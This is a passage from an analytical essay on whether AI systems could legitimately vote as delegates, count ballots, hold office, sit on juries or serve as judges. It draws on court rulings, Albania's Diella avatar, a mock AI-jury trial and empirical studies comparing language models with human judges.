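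Researchers have begun to test the prediction part of this idea. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used language models to predict which policies people preferred among proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models did better than assuming that people always favour the proposals of the candidate closest to their own politics. This is evidence that a delegate could represent someone more precisely than a party does, but the study covered preferences stated in a survey, not votes on bills after a debate.

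Hidalgo's citizens authorise their delegates, so the main objection to the predicted election doesn't apply. However, a citizen who has to approve forty votes a week will probably click through them, making her approval nominal. If she chooses automatic voting, the delegate may go on applying views she no longer holds. The delegate may also keep a record of her votes, which an employer or a violent partner could demand to see, whereas a human proxy could lie about them.

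A more serious problem is that a few companies could supply the models behind millions of delegates. Limiting the number of votes per proxy would then do little. The errors would also no longer be independent, and might become biased. Suppose that A's true support is 50.5% and the system is still right about 99% of voters, but every error turns a vote for A into a vote for B. A's share falls to 49.5%, and B wins. A company could deliberately influence the law through errors of this size, and voters might never notice.

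If the AI delegate were perfect and free of its maker's influence, and the citizen could dismiss it at any time, it would be hard to explain why it was worse than a French proxy. Some people would still object that citizens ought to take part in politics themselves, which is the view behind the German rule, or that only members of a community should vote on its laws. These objections are reasonable but more open to dispute than the objection to taking someone's vote without asking.

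### Counting and certifying

Nobody has a personal right to count ballots, so accuracy alone might decide whether people or machines should do it. Ansolabehere and colleagues (2018) compared original counts with later recounts in Wisconsin and found that scanners had been more accurate, on average, than people counting by hand.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited the use of vote-counting machines in a judgment of 3 March 2009. About two million people had voted in the 2005 federal election on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory. A voter could see a message that the machine had registered her vote, but neither she nor the officials could check afterwards that it had recorded the vote correctly.

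The court held that the constitutional principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law require elections to be public. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without expert knowledge. Official testing of the voting machines couldn't make up for this, since citizens would have to trust the testers. The court also noted that one programming error or act of fraud could affect many machines, whereas fraud with paper ballots usually takes many people and carries a high risk of discovery.

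The judges let the election result stand because they had no evidence that the machines had failed or that anyone had tampered with them. Their objection therefore applied to machines that may have counted every vote correctly. It would apply even to a perfect system, because a citizen who can't check the count can't know that the system is perfect. But it doesn't show that a human must do the counting. The court left room for electronic voting if voters can check a separate record, such as a paper ballot that a machine scans and people can recount.

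It is less clear how far this requirement extends. Officials can check a scanner by counting a random sample of the paper ballots by hand. Anyone can watch, but understanding why the sample is large enough takes some statistics. Cryptographic voting systems are even harder for ordinary citizens to check. Other countries give the requirement less weight. In Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election, more than half of voters cast their ballots online. The German standard seems particularly well suited to elections, because the losing side's supporters have to accept the result and may have little trust in experts the winning side appointed.

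Officials who certify an election result usually have little to decide. In June 2022, the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's Supreme Court ordered them to certify it, and two of the three then did. Software could add up the totals and confirm that every precinct had reported, perhaps better than the commissioners could. The better reason to require a human signature is that someone should be accountable for the statement that officials followed the rules. Disputes over which ballots to accept are separate from certification and usually go to a court.

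### AI candidates

Several people have tried to put an AI system into office. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, traces these attempts to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber started a petition to run a virtual assistant called Alisa for president. Andrew Gray stood for the British Parliament in 2023 and promised to use software called Polis to learn what his constituents wanted. He won 99 of about 36,000 votes. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a plan to let a chatbot make the decisions. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes.

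Gray and Miller would have held the office themselves, and voters could have blamed them for whatever the software recommended. If a majority had knowingly elected Miller, the chatbot's decisions would have had a fair amount of popular authorisation. Many legislators already vote as their party tells them to, although Germany's constitution says that members of parliament are not bound by orders or instructions. Representatives arguably should use their own judgment, but voters who elect a candidate because he promises to follow a chatbot have little reason to complain when he does.

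Voters can authorise a handover of government to an AI system only for a term. A permanent handover, such as to an imagined "President Claude", would deny later voters the same choice.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than any of these candidates, at least in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, an avatar from the government's online services portal, as the world's first virtual minister. He promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

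Diella doesn't appear to be a minister in law. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet names a human for every post and makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry called Diella. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that when the avatar addressed parliament that month, Rama gave it the floor on the grounds that the decree had made Diella his responsibility.

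BiEPAG (2025), a group of Balkan policy analysts, argued that Diella's appointment had no constitutional basis because Albanian law does not provide for an AI minister. The opposition Democratic Party said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. But if Rama answers to parliament for everything Diella does, the arrangement resembles that of a minister who answers for her department's software. Calling Diella a minister adds publicity and may make it less clear who is responsible.

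It is also unclear whether Diella has decided anything. In February 2026 Shehu described it as technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. The actor who provided its face and voice was suing the government, saying she had agreed to their use only for the online assistant. By August, prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee procurement.

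Rama is continuing the project. 24 Ore's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Diella, which still had the title of virtual minister, presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. The same day, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, that would handle a number of procurement processes alongside Diella. He described the two systems' control of the process as still to come, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026).

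Software is much better suited to choosing the winner of a tender than to holding a ministry. A company that bids for a road contract mainly wants the buyer to apply the published criteria correctly and without bribes. If software did this better than officials, the company would have little reason to insist on an official. As Kayser-Bril points out, however, someone could favour a bidder by altering the code or training data, and a system that nobody can audit would hide the interference.

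Rama's latest promise, made in November, partly addresses this. He said that the process would not stay hidden inside Diella and that anyone with a complaint could go through it by hand. Losing bidders would then have much the same protection as the German court gave voters, if the records show why each bid won or lost.

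## Jury trials

Unlike a company that loses a tender, a defendant convicted by an English jury can't ask for the reasons, because jurors give none and usually commit an offence if they reveal what they said to one another. These rules would be strange if a jury's only job were to find out who did what.

### What a jury does besides finding facts

In England and most American courts, the jury for a serious criminal charge is twelve people chosen at random from the local population. They are the defendant's peers in that they are fellow citizens who hold no office; they need not resemble her. They can acquit someone who plainly broke the law, which English lawyers call *jury equity* and Americans call *jury nullification*.

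Jurors' power to acquit for a reason the law doesn't recognise goes back to Bushel's Case of 1670. A London jury had refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, over a street sermon, and the court fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay. The Chief Justice, John Vaughan, freed one of the jailed jurors, Edward Bushel, and held that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. Prosecutors in England and the United States generally can't appeal against an acquittal either, so nobody can stop jurors from using this power.

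In 1985, an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had sent an MP secret documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. It did so even though Ponting admitted sending them and the judge told the jury that his defence had no basis in law. Nobody disputed the main facts, so a perfect fact-finder would not have helped the jury.

An AI system could also acquit people like Ponting, but someone would have to decide when it should. If the government wrote the criteria, the system would be a poor check on the government. If the developer wrote them, a company could decide which laws to enforce. If the system used its own judgment, it would have more power than any jury, because a jury decides only one case and the same model might be used in every courtroom. Its refusal to convict under a law would then amount to repealing that law.

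The power to acquit has also done great harm. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The men confessed to a magazine a few months later. Some people would give up acquittals like Ponting's to prevent ones like these.

Jurors probably don't often defy the law purely because of their values. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had heard. In about 17% of the trials, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, and the reverse happened in about 2%. Kalven and Zeisel attributed only a minority of the disagreements to the jurors' values alone. More often, the jurors also read the evidence differently from the judge. A perfect system would settle the disputes about evidence, so the case for jury equity rests on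 the fairly few trials that would remain.

### Judging people who could judge you

Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), make a more general argument for human jurors in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They accept that machines may one day judge better than people, so they look for a reason to keep human judgment that would still hold if that happened.

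Brennan-Marquez and Henderson start from the idea that citizens of a democracy rule themselves as equals. If some people could judge others without ever facing judgment themselves, the people they judged would not be ruling themselves. So those who make a decision should be open, in a meaningful sense, to the same kind of decision in turn, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call *role-reversibility*. A juror in a theft trial could be a defendant next year, under the same law and before a jury that might include the person she is now judging. Knowing this, she can think "there but for the grace of God go I".

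A machine can't be tried or imprisoned. One argument against machine jurors is that their verdicts, even if correct, wouldn't be acts of self-rule, because machines are permanently outside the group that lives with the judgments. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be defendants.

One objection is that we may want role-reversibility only for its effects. Jurors who could one day be on trial themselves have a reason to be careful and to avoid oppressive verdicts. A machine that was careful and fair anyway wouldn't need that incentive. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that they care about who rules whom, not incentives.

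We can test that reply on a human juror. Suppose a court mistakenly seats a foreign diplomat who has complete immunity from prosecution, and she listens closely and votes for the correct verdict. The defendant seems to have some complaint, since the diplomat helped convict him under a law that can't be enforced against her. But the complaint seems mild, and few people would prefer a wrong verdict from twelve ordinary citizens. Role-reversibility probably matters, but it is hard to believe that it matters more than whether an innocent person goes to prison.

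Real juries also satisfy the ideal only loosely. A retired surgeon on the jury of a teenager accused of street robbery is very unlikely ever to face that charge. Judges can stand trial too, so the argument supports human judges nearly as well as it supports juries. Juries come closer to the ideal mainly because jurors return to ordinary life when the trial ends.

A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. This is plausible if mercy means sparing someone because you recognise that you could have been in their place. An AI system could still be lenient to the same people because of the same facts about their lives, and many defendants would be satisfied with that.

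### The weight of deciding guilt

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Sonali Chakravarti (2026), who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argues that the possibility of hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judgment. Jurors have ties to the defendant, the victim and everyone else the crime affected, and they imagine being in the defendant's position. She thinks the resulting doubt is part of the job rather than a defect.

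Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared that judging and punishing belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase to acknowledge jurors' hesitation. The rule that all twelve must agree also gave jurors moral comfort, because they could share the responsibility. For her, a verdict shows that a group of people is willing to answer for imposing a punishment.

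Part of her argument is that AI tools consider only how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors must ask what kind it is, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the prosecution has brought too little evidence. Current language models can make that distinction, at least in theory. For example, they can distinguish a witness's vague account from an alibi that nobody checked. Because this part of her argument depends on what AI can't do, it would fail the perfect-system test.

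Her remaining claim, that somebody should take responsibility for the punishment, is close to Susienka's argument about dignity. Juries are an awkward example of it. Engin and colleagues want a human official because people can question her and remove her from office, but the law carefully protects jurors from this kind of accountability, so they answer only to their own consciences and to one another. Each juror also bears less responsibility because twelve people share it, and since 1967 England has allowed verdicts by a majority of ten to two.

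It is also unclear who benefits from the jurors' unease. An innocent defendant would surely rather be acquitted by calm jurors than convicted by anguished ones. Chakravarti's better answer is that jury service benefits the community. She wants people to keep some parts of life free of AI so that they stay used to making hard choices without a tool telling them what to do. That seems a good reason to value jury service, though most citizens seldom or never serve.

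### Legitimate courts without juries

Courts can legitimately convict people without a jury, and in much of the world they do. Professional judges decide criminal cases in the Netherlands. Germany has lay judges sit beside professional ones in many cases, but has had no jury in the English sense since 1924. India abandoned juries in the decades after independence. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial doesn't require a jury, and that a jury need not give reasons as long as the defendant can understand why it convicted him.

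Juries are also rare where the constitution guarantees them. The US Supreme Court noted in 2012 that guilty pleas made up 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. Most Americans in prison therefore never had a jury weigh their guilt. Defenders of juries can argue that the option of a trial protects people who plead guilty, because prosecutors have to offer terms that look better than the likely result of a trial. But prosecutors can also threaten a much longer sentence after trial, and some innocent people plead guilty to avoid that risk.

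The requirement of a jury seems to come from particular constitutions. An American defendant who loses her jury without her consent is denied a constitutional right, which a Dutch defendant doesn't have even if she would like a jury.

The requirement of a human could still apply everywhere, even if the requirement of a jury does not. A human judge decides Dutch cases, and a human defendant decides whether to plead guilty. These examples count against the view that legitimate punishment needs ordinary citizens to agonise over each verdict. They are much weaker evidence against role-reversibility, which professional judges can satisfy. But until recently no country had any alternative to human judges, so their use in every legal system is little evidence that they are necessary.

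### Whether a defendant could choose an AI

American defendants can give up their right to a jury, but existing waiver rules don't let them choose an AI system instead. In federal courts, a defendant can waive the jury only if the prosecutor and the court agree, and a judge then decides the case. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement that they agree in 1965. A defendant's consent removes one objection to using a different decision-maker, but only the law can give that decision-maker the power to imprison her.

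Susienka would let defendants choose trial by AI if a legislature authorised it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have more reason to object, because self-rule concerns all citizens and is not the defendant's alone to give up. However, a defendant can already plead guilty and go to prison after a short hearing in which nobody examines the evidence in detail. If we accept that, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to choose a careful trial by a more accurate system.

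The larger worry is that defendants wouldn't remain free to choose. If a trial by AI took place next week and a jury trial in two years, a defendant in jail might choose the AI just to get out sooner. And the more accurate the AI became, the more reason innocent defendants would have to choose it, while guilty ones would prefer to take their chances with a jury. Jurors would realise this and might treat the choice of a jury as evidence of guilt. The few innocent people who wanted a jury on principle would then be more likely to be convicted.

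A legislature could reduce these problems by letting an AI system acquit but not convict. Anyone the system didn't acquit would go before a jury that wasn't told about the AI's review. No one would go to prison without a human verdict, and innocent people would be released sooner. Jurors might still guess that the system had not acquitted the defendant, and victims could object that a machine had ended their case. But most arguments for human jurors concern punishment, so they apply less strongly to an acquittal.

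### A mock trial in North Carolina

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina (UNC) held a mock trial with three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as the jury. Law professor Joseph Kennedy based the case on one he had defended in the school's juvenile clinic. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old accused of robbery at his high school. UNC School of Law's *Law School Students to Argue Before Jury of AI Programs* (2025) describes an imagined legal system of 2036 in which AI jurors have replaced humans to reduce bias.

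The trial had no script. A data librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments live and gave the text to the three models, according to UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. The models then deliberated with one another and unanimously acquitted Justus, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). In the real case, a judge had convicted the teenager and an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

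The exercise can't show that AI corrected a biased court, because nobody established independently whether the real teenager was guilty. The real judge heard different witnesses, and the man who adapted the case had been the defence lawyer. The models read a transcript and couldn't see anyone's face, which might have made them either better or worse at judging honesty. Their unanimity is also weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, since the models probably learned from much of the same text and could influence one another while they deliberated.

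The event compared the chatbots' verdicts with a judge's, not a jury's. To learn whether AI jurors are more accurate or less biased than human ones, researchers would need to run many trials with known answers, rerun them with only the defendant's race changed, and give the same transcripts to human mock jurors. The organisers presented the event as a way to provoke discussion, and it seems to have done that well. It also showed that existing chatbots can follow a short trial and return a verdict. If they had agreed with the judge, the arguments about who should decide would be unchanged.

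### Fewer juries in England and Wales

A recent dispute in England and Wales shows how much delay a legal system will tolerate to keep juries. Many offences there, such as theft, are "either-way", meaning they can be tried by a jury in the Crown Court or by magistrates, who are mostly unpaid volunteers. Even if the magistrates are willing to hear a case, the defendant can insist on a jury.

In February 2026, the government introduced a bill to end the right to choose a jury trial. Judges would also have sat alone in Crown Court cases where the likely sentence was under three years. Siân Berry, a Green MP, cited the government's estimate that ending the right to choose would halve the number of jury trials (Hansard, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Two days later, she argued that the government was in effect abolishing jury equity (Hansard, *Courts and Tribunals Bill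 (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

The government's argument was about delay, not about whether judges reach better verdicts. By the autumn, nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, and almost a third had been waiting for a year or longer. Long waits harm victims and innocent defendants, and witnesses forget things.

Opponents had reasons of both kinds. New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people, including 22 retired judges, signed a letter against the jury reforms before the first main vote in March, which the government won by 304 to 203. In June, a committee of MPs warned that the plan could increase mistrust among Black people. In 2022, 26% of Black defendants chose a Crown Court trial, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race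 relations*. If Black defendants choose juries because they expect magistrates to treat them unfairly, fairer magistrates would remove that objection.

On 4 October 2026, the government dropped most of the judge-only trials. The justice secretary, Alex Norris, said he had heard "the strength of feeling" about them. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), the remaining reforms will give courts the final say on where to hear a case, let magistrates give longer sentences, and let judges hear long, technical fraud cases alone. The bill is not yet law, but it passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

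Even the reduced bill would take the choice of a jury away from people accused of lesser crimes because trials take too long, whereas no government would propose to skip the vote in a few towns because counting took too long. Most of the bill's opponents accept that magistrates should try minor offences. In practice, the English system treats lay judgment as valuable enough to justify long delays in serious cases, but not in every case. The dispute was over which humans should judge, so it doesn't show how people would weigh the same delays against an AI verdict. The government does want AI to help schedule cases, and the only obvious reason to insist on a human for that is that the software might do it badly.

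### Helping jurors follow the evidence

The government wants to remove juries from long fraud trials partly because months of technical evidence are a burden on jurors. AI could lighten that burden while leaving the verdict to the jury. It could find every email between two directors in a set of 40,000 documents, translate a recorded call, or draw a timeline of payments with a link to each bank statement. Chakravarti firmly opposes AI jurors but accepts that AI might help human jurors see their task more clearly.

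When AI organizes evidence for a jury, the main concern is reliability. A timeline that leaves out one payment could mislead all twelve jurors if they see the evidence only through the tool. Both sides should therefore be able to check the tool's output and challenge it in open court. They could not do this if a juror privately asked a chatbot about the case, and in England that juror might also break the law against jurors doing their own research.

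A tool that told jurors how likely the defendant was to be guilty would come much closer to replacing them. Jurors who see "97% likely" may discuss the case for an hour and then adopt the number, so the verdict would be theirs in name only. They might also forget that they are free to acquit someone like Ponting, whose figure would have been close to 100%.

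## Judges, sentencing and arbitration

When American judges sentence someone, the file often contains a computer's estimate of how likely that person is to commit another crime. Few people object to this as strongly as they would to giving jurors a computer's judgment of who was guilty. One reason is that judges do several jobs, and a human seems more important for some than for others.

Suppose a judge sitting without a jury tries a man for burglary. She has to find out whether he was in the house, and then apply the settled definition of burglary to what he did. She also exercises discretion, such as when she lets the defence call a witness at the last minute. If he had stayed outside and steered a delivery robot into the house, a court might have to decide for the first time whether that counts as entering, and so develop the law for later cases. If he is guilty, the judge also has to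 punish him.

Outside jury trials, hardly anyone claims that a human must find the facts even if a machine would do it better. People who worry about machines applying settled rules also worry mostly about mistakes. Developing the law is different because the court makes a rule for everyone, somewhat as a parliament does. Susienka's argument that somebody should bear the moral weight applies most directly to punishment. Attitudes to discretion depend on the decision. Nobody much minds whether a human or a machine sets the date of a hearing, but many people want a human to decide whether to show mercy.

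### An AI judge that persuades

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Volokh (2019) defends using AI judges for nearly all of this work. He thinks we should evaluate a judge by its written opinions and ignore how it arrives at them.

His test is a blind competition. A program and, say, ten average judges would decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote each one. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge, though a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appeal judges who usually get that job.

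The panel members would decide which opinions persuaded them. Volokh chooses persuasion because there is no objective measure of a correct legal ruling. An evaluator who is convinced by an opinion believes its legal analysis is right, so it would be odd for her to call its author bad at judging. Fact-finding needs a different test, in which the contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

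Volokh proposes that courts first use an AI program as an assistant that drafts opinions. If judges almost never needed to change its drafts, he would promote it to judge, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work when it makes her a partner. An AI judge would avoid some human prejudices, such as favouring lawyers who donated to the judge's election campaign.

Persuasion is a risky measure, though, because a good advocate can persuade people of things that are false. Volokh's AI judge would be an advocate, since it would write the best argument for each possible result and then pick the most persuasive. He says that evaluators must believe the result is right, not just admire the writing, but a good enough writer might convince one panel that the plaintiff should win and another that the defendant should. A better test would have the system write an opinion for each side and show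 each opinion to a different panel. If both panels were convinced, the system's persuasiveness would be poor evidence that it judges well.

Passing even this version would show only that a system was competent. Volokh accepts that AI judges would need special authorisation. He reads the US Constitution as assuming human judges, and thinks such a large change should have the support of more than a bare majority. So he treats legitimacy as something citizens can give an AI judge by changing the law. That seems right for much of what judges do, because nobody has a personal right to judge someone else's case in the way that a voter has a right to their own vote.

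### Rules and sympathy

Researchers have started to compare language models with real judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent or departed from it.

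Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

In a later lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, on which state's law should apply to a dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

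If a judge's job is to apply settled rules, these results favour the AI. Whether a war criminal seems likeable is legally irrelevant to most appeals, and a defendant who lost because he seemed unpleasant would have good reason to complain. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democracy in which human legislators write the laws and a model called "Judge.AI" applies them. The model could also tell people in advance whether a planned action was legal. Kieffaber thinks consistent textualists have to welcome this system, since they believe judges should follow the words of a law and leave the legislature to decide whether the law is wise.

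People who want judges to soften harsh rules will read the same results differently. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to be just, they tended to disregard the law. Some prompts made them a little less rigid.

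Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this may no longer be true. Even if it is, rigidity is a kind of error, so the experiments are not a reason to keep human judges permanently. They are useful for deciding which cases to give a model now.

### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

Volokh's test and the experiments both rely on somebody being able to recognise a better decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Cox (2026) argues that in hard cases we often can't, because a judge can know all the facts and still be unsure what a judge ought to do. She calls this normative uncertainty. It differs from disagreement between people because it would trouble even a judge sitting alone.

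Cox first uses this to attack a popular argument for human judges, that they can give the real reasons for their decisions and machines can't. In her example, a cyclist sues a security researcher who saw an empty driverless car heading for a crowd and hacked it to make it turn, knowing it would hit the cyclist. Under one legal theory, the researcher must pay because she used the cyclist merely as a means of saving others. Under another, the public emergency is a complete defence. The judge finds the two theories equally plausible, and each implies that the opposite ruling would be obviously and seriously wrong.

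Cox argues that it would be rational for the judge to flip a coin. But he shouldn't mention the coin in his opinion, because under both theories a coin toss is no basis for the ruling. So he writes an opinion that gives only the winning theory's reasons. Although he has acted conscientiously, his explanation leaves out how he decided between the theories.

The example is extreme, but Cox makes a good case that the same thing happens with less embarrassing tie-breakers, such as which side could more easily bear the loss. Written reasons are still useful because the loser can appeal against bad ones, but that is true whether a human or an AI wrote them.

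Cox then addresses people like Huq, who would give the decision to whoever decides better. The usual advice for building an AI judge is to choose the most plausible legal theory and apply it consistently, which Cox thinks is irrational. Suppose we are 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and give a 10% chance to another on which ruling for the defendant would be a terrible one. If a minor mistake does 1 unit of harm and a terrible one does 50, ruling for the plaintiff has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and ruling for the defendant has an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5, but a machine that always followed the most plausible theory would rule for the defendant.

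The sum works only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale, and Cox stresses that they often don't. She has no general solution and doubts that anyone else has. She proposes asking how much we should decide at once. A rule built into a machine settles thousands of cases before anyone has seen what is unusual about them, whereas a judge can settle one case and leave the rest for later. Deciding in advance suits driving, where there is no time to deliberate, but it suits courts less well because they exist partly to confront hard cases.

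This objection is strong against a machine with one legal theory built in, but much weaker against current language models, which can set out several theories, give a confidence level for each and take account of the stakes in a particular case. Cox herself accepts that machines which proceed cautiously and ask people questions might be suitable for courts, and she suggests that judges could use chatbots to look for conflicts in their own principles.

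What remains of her argument affects the perfect-system test. If nobody knows the right ruling, we can't confirm that a system is as accurate as the best human. We then have to ask who should decide, which is mostly a matter of legitimacy. The case for requiring humans is therefore stronger for developing the law than for applying it.

### Keeping courts independent

If an AI system took over judging, the government might gain power over the courts. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as the most serious long-term danger, although it is otherwise quite favourable to AI judges. It relies on a study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, the algorithm could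 have cut missed court dates and new arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

Simulations like these involve some guesswork, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Still, the article makes the good point that an algorithm lets citizens see how much crime they would have to accept in return for jailing fewer people, a trade-off otherwise hidden in thousands of separate rulings by judges.

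The danger to judicial independence comes later, once a system can do everything a judge does. The article predicts that courts without humans would have less democratic legitimacy. Legislators would then feel justified in writing ever more detailed rules that leave the system less discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for the system or for the law it applied, and even politicians who valued independent courts would come under pressure to interfere. Courts would gradually lose their ability to protect minorities from the majority.

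The first step is the least certain, because people might come to trust AI judges more than human ones, which would give legislators less excuse to restrict them. A simpler threat doesn't depend on public trust. A government with AI judges would need far fewer people to cooperate, as a minister does after replacing caseworkers with software, and it might get different rulings just by changing the model. An independent body could control the updates and publish each version so that outsiders could test it, but the government would then have a strong reason to take over that body.

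This objection applies even to a system that judges perfectly, because the people who control it could change it later. But it doesn't require a human judge in every case. A country could let AI decide small claims and keep human judges for disputes in which the government is a party and for appeals that develop the law.

### Scores that inform a sentence

So far, courts have mostly used software for advice. The best-known ruling on how far judges may rely on that advice is *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

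Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on groups of people denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges must not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether that person can safely serve the sentence in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports containing scores must warn them of the scores' limitations.

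The court wanted scores to inform sentences without deciding them, but it is hard to say what that means in a single case. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have given him the same sentence without the score. If that is true of every case, the scores are useless, and if it isn't, some people go to prison because of a score. The most sensible reading is that a score may change the sentence, provided that the judge really weighs it against everything else and feels free to reject it.

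Outsiders can't easily verify that a judge reached her decision independently of the score. Cox's argument suggests that her stated reasons may not be the ones that moved her, so a list of independent reasons is weak evidence that the score didn't determine her decision. Automation bias makes this problem worse.

The score also involves a choice the judge never sees. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that many classifiers calculate a number and compare it with a cut-off. A lower cut-off for "high risk" misses fewer people who will reoffend but wrongly labels more people who won't, so whoever sets it decides which error is worse.

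A better reason to stop a score from setting the length of a sentence is that even a perfect prediction of reoffending doesn't measure how much punishment somebody deserves for what she has already done. This objection applies to risk scores but not to AI in general, since a language model could be asked to consider desert as well. Someone who still objected to letting that model decide the sentence would need an argument like Susienka's.

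### Which hearings people think are fair

Any government that wanted AI judges would also have to consider whether people would accept them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of imagined proceedings. The three cases concerned a refund for a damaged camera, bail and a sentence for manslaughter (National Center for State Courts, 2023), and the person concerned lost in each. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

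Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of AI judges as well as human ones, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. Decisions that were easy to understand also raised fairness ratings. Participants rated an AI judge that offered a hearing about as fair as a human judge who did not. This matters in practice because many people with small claims never get a proper hearing.

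Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred human judges, and found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person or let them have their say. This is some evidence that most people's objections are about reliability, although the analysis was exploratory and the participants had nothing at stake. Someone awaiting their own sentence might care more about being understood.

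*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Letting a human see an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

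So courts could apparently make AI decisions seem fair by having a judge sign them, even if she barely reviewed them. This makes perceived fairness a poor guide to whether human review helps, but courts with a backlog to reduce will be tempted to rely on it.

### What courts and lawmakers have reserved

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had asked it about an autistic child's right to treatment free of charge and had included the answers in his ruling. The court found no violation of due process, because he had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must say so and check the results. It also told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines.

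When a judge consults AI only after reaching a decision, the order of events shows that the decision was hers. But a general rule requiring that order would permit AI mainly when it can do the least good. A judge who has already made up her mind is unlikely to change it, and may simply collect support for what she already thinks.

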